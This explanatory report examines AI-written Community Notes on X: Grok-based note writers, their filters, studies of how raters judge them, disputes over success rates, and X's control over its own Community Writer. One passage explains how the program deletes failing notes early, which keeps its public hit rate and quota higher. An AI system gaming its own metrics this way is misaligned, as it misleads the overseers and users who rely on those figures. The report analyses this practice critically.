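Two versions of Grok research the flood photograph, and both can search the web and X and examine images and video. Grok 4.20 works from detailed instructions about what makes a good note. CN Grok needs only brief ones because X has trained it further on data about what people found helpful. It also receives sources that users suggested in their requests. Either model can decline to write a note if the post needs no correction or the model finds no adequate source. Otherwise, the program collects up to three drafts from each model at once and uses ClaimOpinion to pick the best.

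CN Grok implements part of the June 2025 proposal. Outside developers would find it hard to do the same because X bars them from using its interfaces or content to train or fine-tune foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI note writers run on.

Most drafts fail the next filters. The first uses another specially trained version of Grok to predict whether raters will find the note helpful, with a stricter standard for posts from the larger feeds. The second compares the draft with the program's 100 latest Helpful notes and 100 latest failures, and rejects it if it repeats a specific mistake.

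For posts with images or video, the program also compares a screenshot of the post with full-page screenshots of the sources. If a note says that a flood photograph is old, the source has to show the same photograph in its original context, so an article about a similar flood is not enough. A draft that fails the first comparison is kept only if it passes three more.

These filters save quota and ratings. The program drafted notes for about 112 of every 1,000 posts in the XXL feed and submitted notes for only 13.

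If the program first handled a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested better sources. It can also propose a revised version of a note that has not reached Helpful status, one hour and three hours after submitting the original. Another filter blocks revisions that change too little, so that contributors do not have to rate nearly the same note twice.

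Once contributors start rating the note, the program checks the ratings every minute. A statistical model predicts whether the note will succeed, based on the number of favorable and unfavorable ratings from each side of the viewpoint divide and from the middle. If failure looks likely, the program deletes the note, sometimes after only three ratings. This spares other contributors from rating it.

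Deleting a note does not free up quota, because deleted notes still count as submissions, but it can keep the hit rate from falling. If the writer with 14 Helpful and 2 Not Helpful notes had deleted those two before they received that status, its hit rate would have been 14 percent and its quota 170 notes a day instead of 110. Smaller writers cannot easily do this because they lack access to live ratings.

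### Collaborative notes

On February 5, 2026, X began testing notes that contributors and AI improve together. When an eligible contributor requests a note on an English-language post, Grok drafts one, and other contributors can rate it and suggest changes. At first only "top writers" could start the process, according to *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (Engadget, 2026). Top writers have a lifetime hit rate of at least 4 percent and a writing impact (Helpful notes minus Not Helpful notes) of at least 10.

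X later let any contributor with a writing impact of 5 or more request a collaborative note. At launch, contributors needed a writing impact of 2 to suggest changes, according to *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026). X now accepts suggestions from anyone who can write notes and whose writing impact is not negative.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Grok drafts a note using the post, its comments, any images or video, and existing notes. Automatic checks reject a draft if it is not in English, contains spam, has an unusual style or gets a low accuracy estimate from a language model. The system tries up to ten more times before giving up. Contributors rate the drafts that pass.

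As ratings and suggestions come in, the system decides whether to replace the note based on whether the story has changed, whether any suggestions should be adopted, and whether a new version would differ enough to matter. It replaces a Not Helpful note fairly readily but requires a very strong reason to change a Helpful one, unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. Contributors learn whether the system accepted their suggestions.

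Specific suggestions are the most likely to be adopted. De and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort 10,458 suggestions by type and Grok 4.20 to judge whether the next version of the note had adopted them. They could assess adoption for 7,004 suggestions. The new versions incorporated 37.7 percent of criticisms of sources and 31.3 percent of edits to style or wording, but only 1.2 percent of moral or personal judgments and 4 percent of objections to the use of AI.

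Each new version counts as a separate note, so it starts without the previous version's ratings. Only 40.9 percent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. An improved note can therefore be further from Helpful status than the draft it replaced, because it has fewer ratings. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how the other raters' opinions would have changed.

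## What AI-written notes have changed, and who controls them

AI writers went from producing almost none of the visible notes to producing half of them in about eight months. In September 2025, when X admitted the first AI writers, they proposed 93 notes and people proposed 59,880, according to the R Street Institute. The Tow Center reported in the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) that by early November, eight AI accounts were writing between 5 and 10 percent of the notes that became visible each day. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

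The online tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, which counts collaborative notes as AI, put AI's share of Helpful notes at 53.6 percent over a week in mid-May, after a peak of 58.8 percent on May 5. In September 2026, the latest month with a figure, six accounts wrote 55 percent of all Helpful notes, and all six belong to the Community Writer, the program that X's own staff run. The 55 percent figure comes from DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, an October newsletter from Indicator that she wrote with Alexios Mantzarlis and Craig Silverman.

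Over four weeks in June, the Community Writer wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of Helpful ones, while its notes received 22 percent of contributors' ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. Per rating, it therefore produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes as everyone else combined. It needs fewer ratings because it skips unpromising posts and deletes failing notes before more people rate them.

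X reports that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86 percent between the start of September 2025 and September 20, 2026. Among posts that had a Helpful note in June, 42 percent had only AI notes proposed, 30 percent had only human notes proposed, and 28 percent had both.

### How contributors rate AI notes

To test the quality of AI notes in the field, Li and Bakker (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 through January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The bot published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

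Their statistical model predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, from whether a human or an AI wrote the note and from the rater's political position. It also allows for differences between individual notes and raters. Contributors in the political center gave human notes about 0.79 on average and AI notes about 0.10 more. In a version of the model with three political groups, the AI notes' advantage was also about 0.10 on the left but only about 0.01 on the right.

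The main model also predicts that AI notes lose their advantage among contributors who are well to the right. A contributor with a rater factor of +0.8 would rate an AI note about 0.09 lower than a human one, while a contributor on the left, at −0.8, would still rate it about 0.05 higher. These predictions depend on the shape of the fitted curve, but they suggest that AI notes appeal least to some of the people whose agreement the bridging algorithm requires.

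AI notes did best on health and on conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. On posts about AI-generated content, they had little or no advantage. The bot could not search for earlier copies of an image or use a detector such as Google's SynthID. Li and Bakker's result does not support the R Street Institute's suggestion that AI writers are naturally good at spotting altered media, which the institute based on their frequent use of the manipulated media tag.

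The AI notes were rated better, but only 13.1 percent of them reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0 percent of the human notes. The main reason seems to be that the AI notes often came later. X offered posts to the bot only after enough users had flagged them, and on posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66 percent of their notes before the bot wrote its own. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, and the scoring formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

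To remove this handicap, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher than human notes, averaging 0.21 against 0.18. They also reached Helpful status slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71 percent of the time and rated the AI note higher in 54 percent of the remaining cases.

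### Why the success rates disagree

The R Street Institute found that 18.0 percent of AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. It compared 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts with all 392,451 notes that people wrote in the same seven months.

| Source | Notes counted | AI notes with Helpful status | Human notes with Helpful status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and people, on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
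| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| DiResta | X's six accounts, including deleted notes | About 9% | Not given |

The choice of posts accounts for much of the disagreement. People can write notes on any post, including obscure crypto scams that few raters will see, and X never shows notes in which they argue that a post is not misleading. Without those notes, the human rate in R Street's data would be about 10.9 percent. AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned. On the posts that Li and Bakker's bot picked, human notes succeeded 18.0 percent of the time, about twice their usual rate. R Street's comparison therefore reflects which posts AI writers work on more than how well they write.

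Deleted notes seem to drop out of X's public note files, which would raise success rates based on those files, probably including R Street's. For example, if a writer submits 100 notes, deletes 40 that are doing badly, and gets nine rated Helpful, its success rate is 9 percent of the notes it submitted but 15 percent of those that remain.

In Miller and colleagues' June figures, which include deleted notes, the Community Writer submitted about 40,050 notes, and 3,637 of them (9.1 percent) were rated Helpful. DiResta's briefing gives the same rate, which she and her co-authors describe as similar to those of other leading bots and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

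The R Street Institute prefers to count only notes that received a verdict. By that measure, 88.8 percent of AI notes and 68.5 percent of human notes succeeded. But a writer can raise this figure too by deleting notes before raters reject them.

### Ratings and accuracy

AI notes' advantage in ratings lies mostly in tone and sourcing. A model can improve both without getting more facts right, so higher ratings do not show that AI notes are more accurate. Contributors can give reasons for a rating, and in Li and Bakker's data, those who found fault with a note called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0 and 22.6 percent). They called AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4 and 22.3 percent) and complained less about their sources.

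The most distinctive complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need a note. Critics gave this reason in 36.6 percent of their ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7 percent for human notes, often because the bot had taken a joke or an opinion literally. In one of R Street's examples, an AI writer correctly explained a meme character's origin under a post that was only a joke about pop culture.

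The Tow Center also found plain errors. One bot wrote that a September 2025 incident involving US immigration agents had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021. Another called Trump a private citizen while he was president. Raters kept both notes from the public.

An AI writer also wrote the note that wrongly dated footage of the No Kings protest to 2017. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim and later deleted his post. The bot eventually corrected itself.

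Evidence on the accuracy of human notes is better, at least for notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Allen and colleagues (2024), whom Miller and colleagues cite, judged 97 percent of the vaccine notes they examined entirely accurate. AI writers arrived later, so the result doesn't apply to them.

### Collaborative notes

Collaborative notes rarely reach the public, but they improve with revision. De and colleagues examined 19,146 versions of them on 10,600 posts, up to May 5, 2026. Final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts, and notes with seven or more versions improved most. Gains were among the largest after suggestions that disputed a central claim, and smaller after suggestions from people with extreme rater factors.

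Even so, only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes. Counting each version separately lowers the rate, but not enough to explain the gap. Even if every Helpful version were on a different post, only about 3 percent of the posts would have had one.

The main problem is a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one. Since a note needs about ten ratings to reach Helpful status, most collaborative notes had no real chance of reaching it, however good they were. Many raters also do not return after a revision. Among notes that had a fifth version, only 21.7 percent of those who rated the first version also rated the fifth.

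De and colleagues suggest that some people dislike working on AI drafts or feel obliged to write suggestions. Those who take part are mostly experienced contributors, and their political views are more polarized than those of other raters, which may make agreement harder.

Collaborative notes reach posts that others neglect. On 76.5 percent of the posts with a collaborative note, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. Those posts may be harder to correct or less widely seen, so the low success rate of collaborative notes can't be cleanly compared with that of other notes.

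### The Los Angeles vote count

More AI notes cannot help when raters refuse to agree. The rumor that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 late votes in Los Angeles came from a screenshot taken during a one-minute delay between two updates to the Associated Press's automated results feed. The first update added votes for one group of candidates, including Mayor Karen Bass, and the second added votes for a group that included Pratt. Over the two updates, he gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass or the other leading challenger.

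DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that had repeated the claim and drawn about 25 million views in total. She judged 51 of the notes accurate, and AI bots had written 13 of those without human help. Eight other notes defended the claim. None of the 60 reached Helpful status. Almost all the accurate notes had plenty of ratings, so they fell short because raters disagreed, even though the county's results were public and the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, had called the claim false.

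X's collaborative note tool also made a mistake, on a post with 2.9 million views. Its first note confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly shown, which seemed to support the rumor. The tool later revised the note to give the correct explanation, but neither version became public.

AI writers may still do better than people on political subjects in general. The R Street Institute found that 15.8 percent of AI notes on politics reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7 percent of human notes, although AI and human writers chose different posts.

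Notes on fresh election rumors are also hard to write, because there is often no source to cite until someone investigates what happened. DiResta learned this from running her own bot, which many official websites block. On Election Day, the officials who know the answer are busy running the election.

### X's own writers

Until the fall of 2026, outsiders thought independent developers ran the leading bots. Indicator wrote in May that power over the notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In June the R Street Institute described the most productive AI writers as the work of small operators, often individuals, though it admitted in the same study that it could not tell who ran the accounts. The institute used these writers' success to argue against state AI laws that small developers would struggle to follow.

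Then X's staff published their paper on the Community Writer, along with its code and a list of its accounts. DiResta and her co-authors calculated that these accounts had written more than 90 percent of all notes by AI writers in September.

They object that Community Notes was supposed to move decisions about misinformation from the company to its users, and that X has now taken back much of this power. They acknowledge that people still have to approve the notes, but X has advantages that outsiders lack. It runs its own models on its own systems, while other developers must pay to use Grok or to search X, where much of the evidence for notes is found. In June the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes, or 66 for each one that reached Helpful status, which few unpaid volunteers could afford to do.

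X responds in Miller and colleagues' paper that its program, the Community Writer, gets no special treatment. The program runs outside the company's internal systems and uses only the public interface for AI writers. It has to pass the same admission tests and keep to the same quota as other AI writers, and anyone may copy its code. Contributors decide which of its notes appear, through the same open algorithm that scores all other notes.

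These are real safeguards, and more than nine in ten of the program's June submissions did not reach Helpful status. But X still has advantages over outsiders who follow the same rules. Each account has its own quota of up to 500 notes a day, so the Community Writer needed at least three accounts to submit about 1,430 a day in June. Outsiders can run several accounts too, as Li and Bakker did, but they have to pay for all the drafts. X has also trained a version of Grok specifically to write notes, while its terms restrict what outsiders can do with its data.

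Human approval limits X's power over Community Notes but does not remove it. Raters can reject bad notes, but they can only approve notes that someone has proposed, so X's program now influences which false claims get corrected and how the corrections are worded. The program writes more than half of all public notes, and X could switch it off. People can still write notes on posts the program ignores, so X alone cannot keep a subject out of Community Notes.

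Raters would have difficulty noticing a bias in which posts the program selects. Researchers could look for one by comparing the posts in X's feeds with those the program writes notes on. Posts that Musk supports would be an obvious place to start, since he promoted the Los Angeles rumor.

### Whether AI is displacing human writers

X describes AI notes as an addition to human ones, and people have kept writing. They proposed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, while AI output grew rapidly. AI writers still accounted for only about an eighth of proposed notes in March, but the June figures suggest that people kept writing as that share grew. If the Community Writer's 40,050 submissions were 41 percent of the total, everyone else, mostly people, proposed about 58,000 notes in 28 days, or just over 2,000 a day. That is about the same daily rate as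 people's in September 2025.

But fewer human notes now seem to reach the public. If 100 Helpful notes a day appeared before AI writers arrived, an 86 percent increase brings the total to 186. X's six accounts wrote 55 percent of those, or about 102. That leaves at most 84 for people and all other AI writers together, so Helpful notes by people have fallen by at least 16 percent. This estimate is rough because the two percentages cover slightly different weeks.

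AI may not be the only cause. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes had mostly been falling during 2025, before AI writers arrived. Newcomers were also giving up sooner.

X's explanation of its June figures nevertheless implies that AI notes displace some human ones. Miller and colleagues infer that when only AI had proposed notes on a post, people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. So the 42 percent of posts with only AI notes presumably include some that people would otherwise have covered, as well as others that would have had no note.
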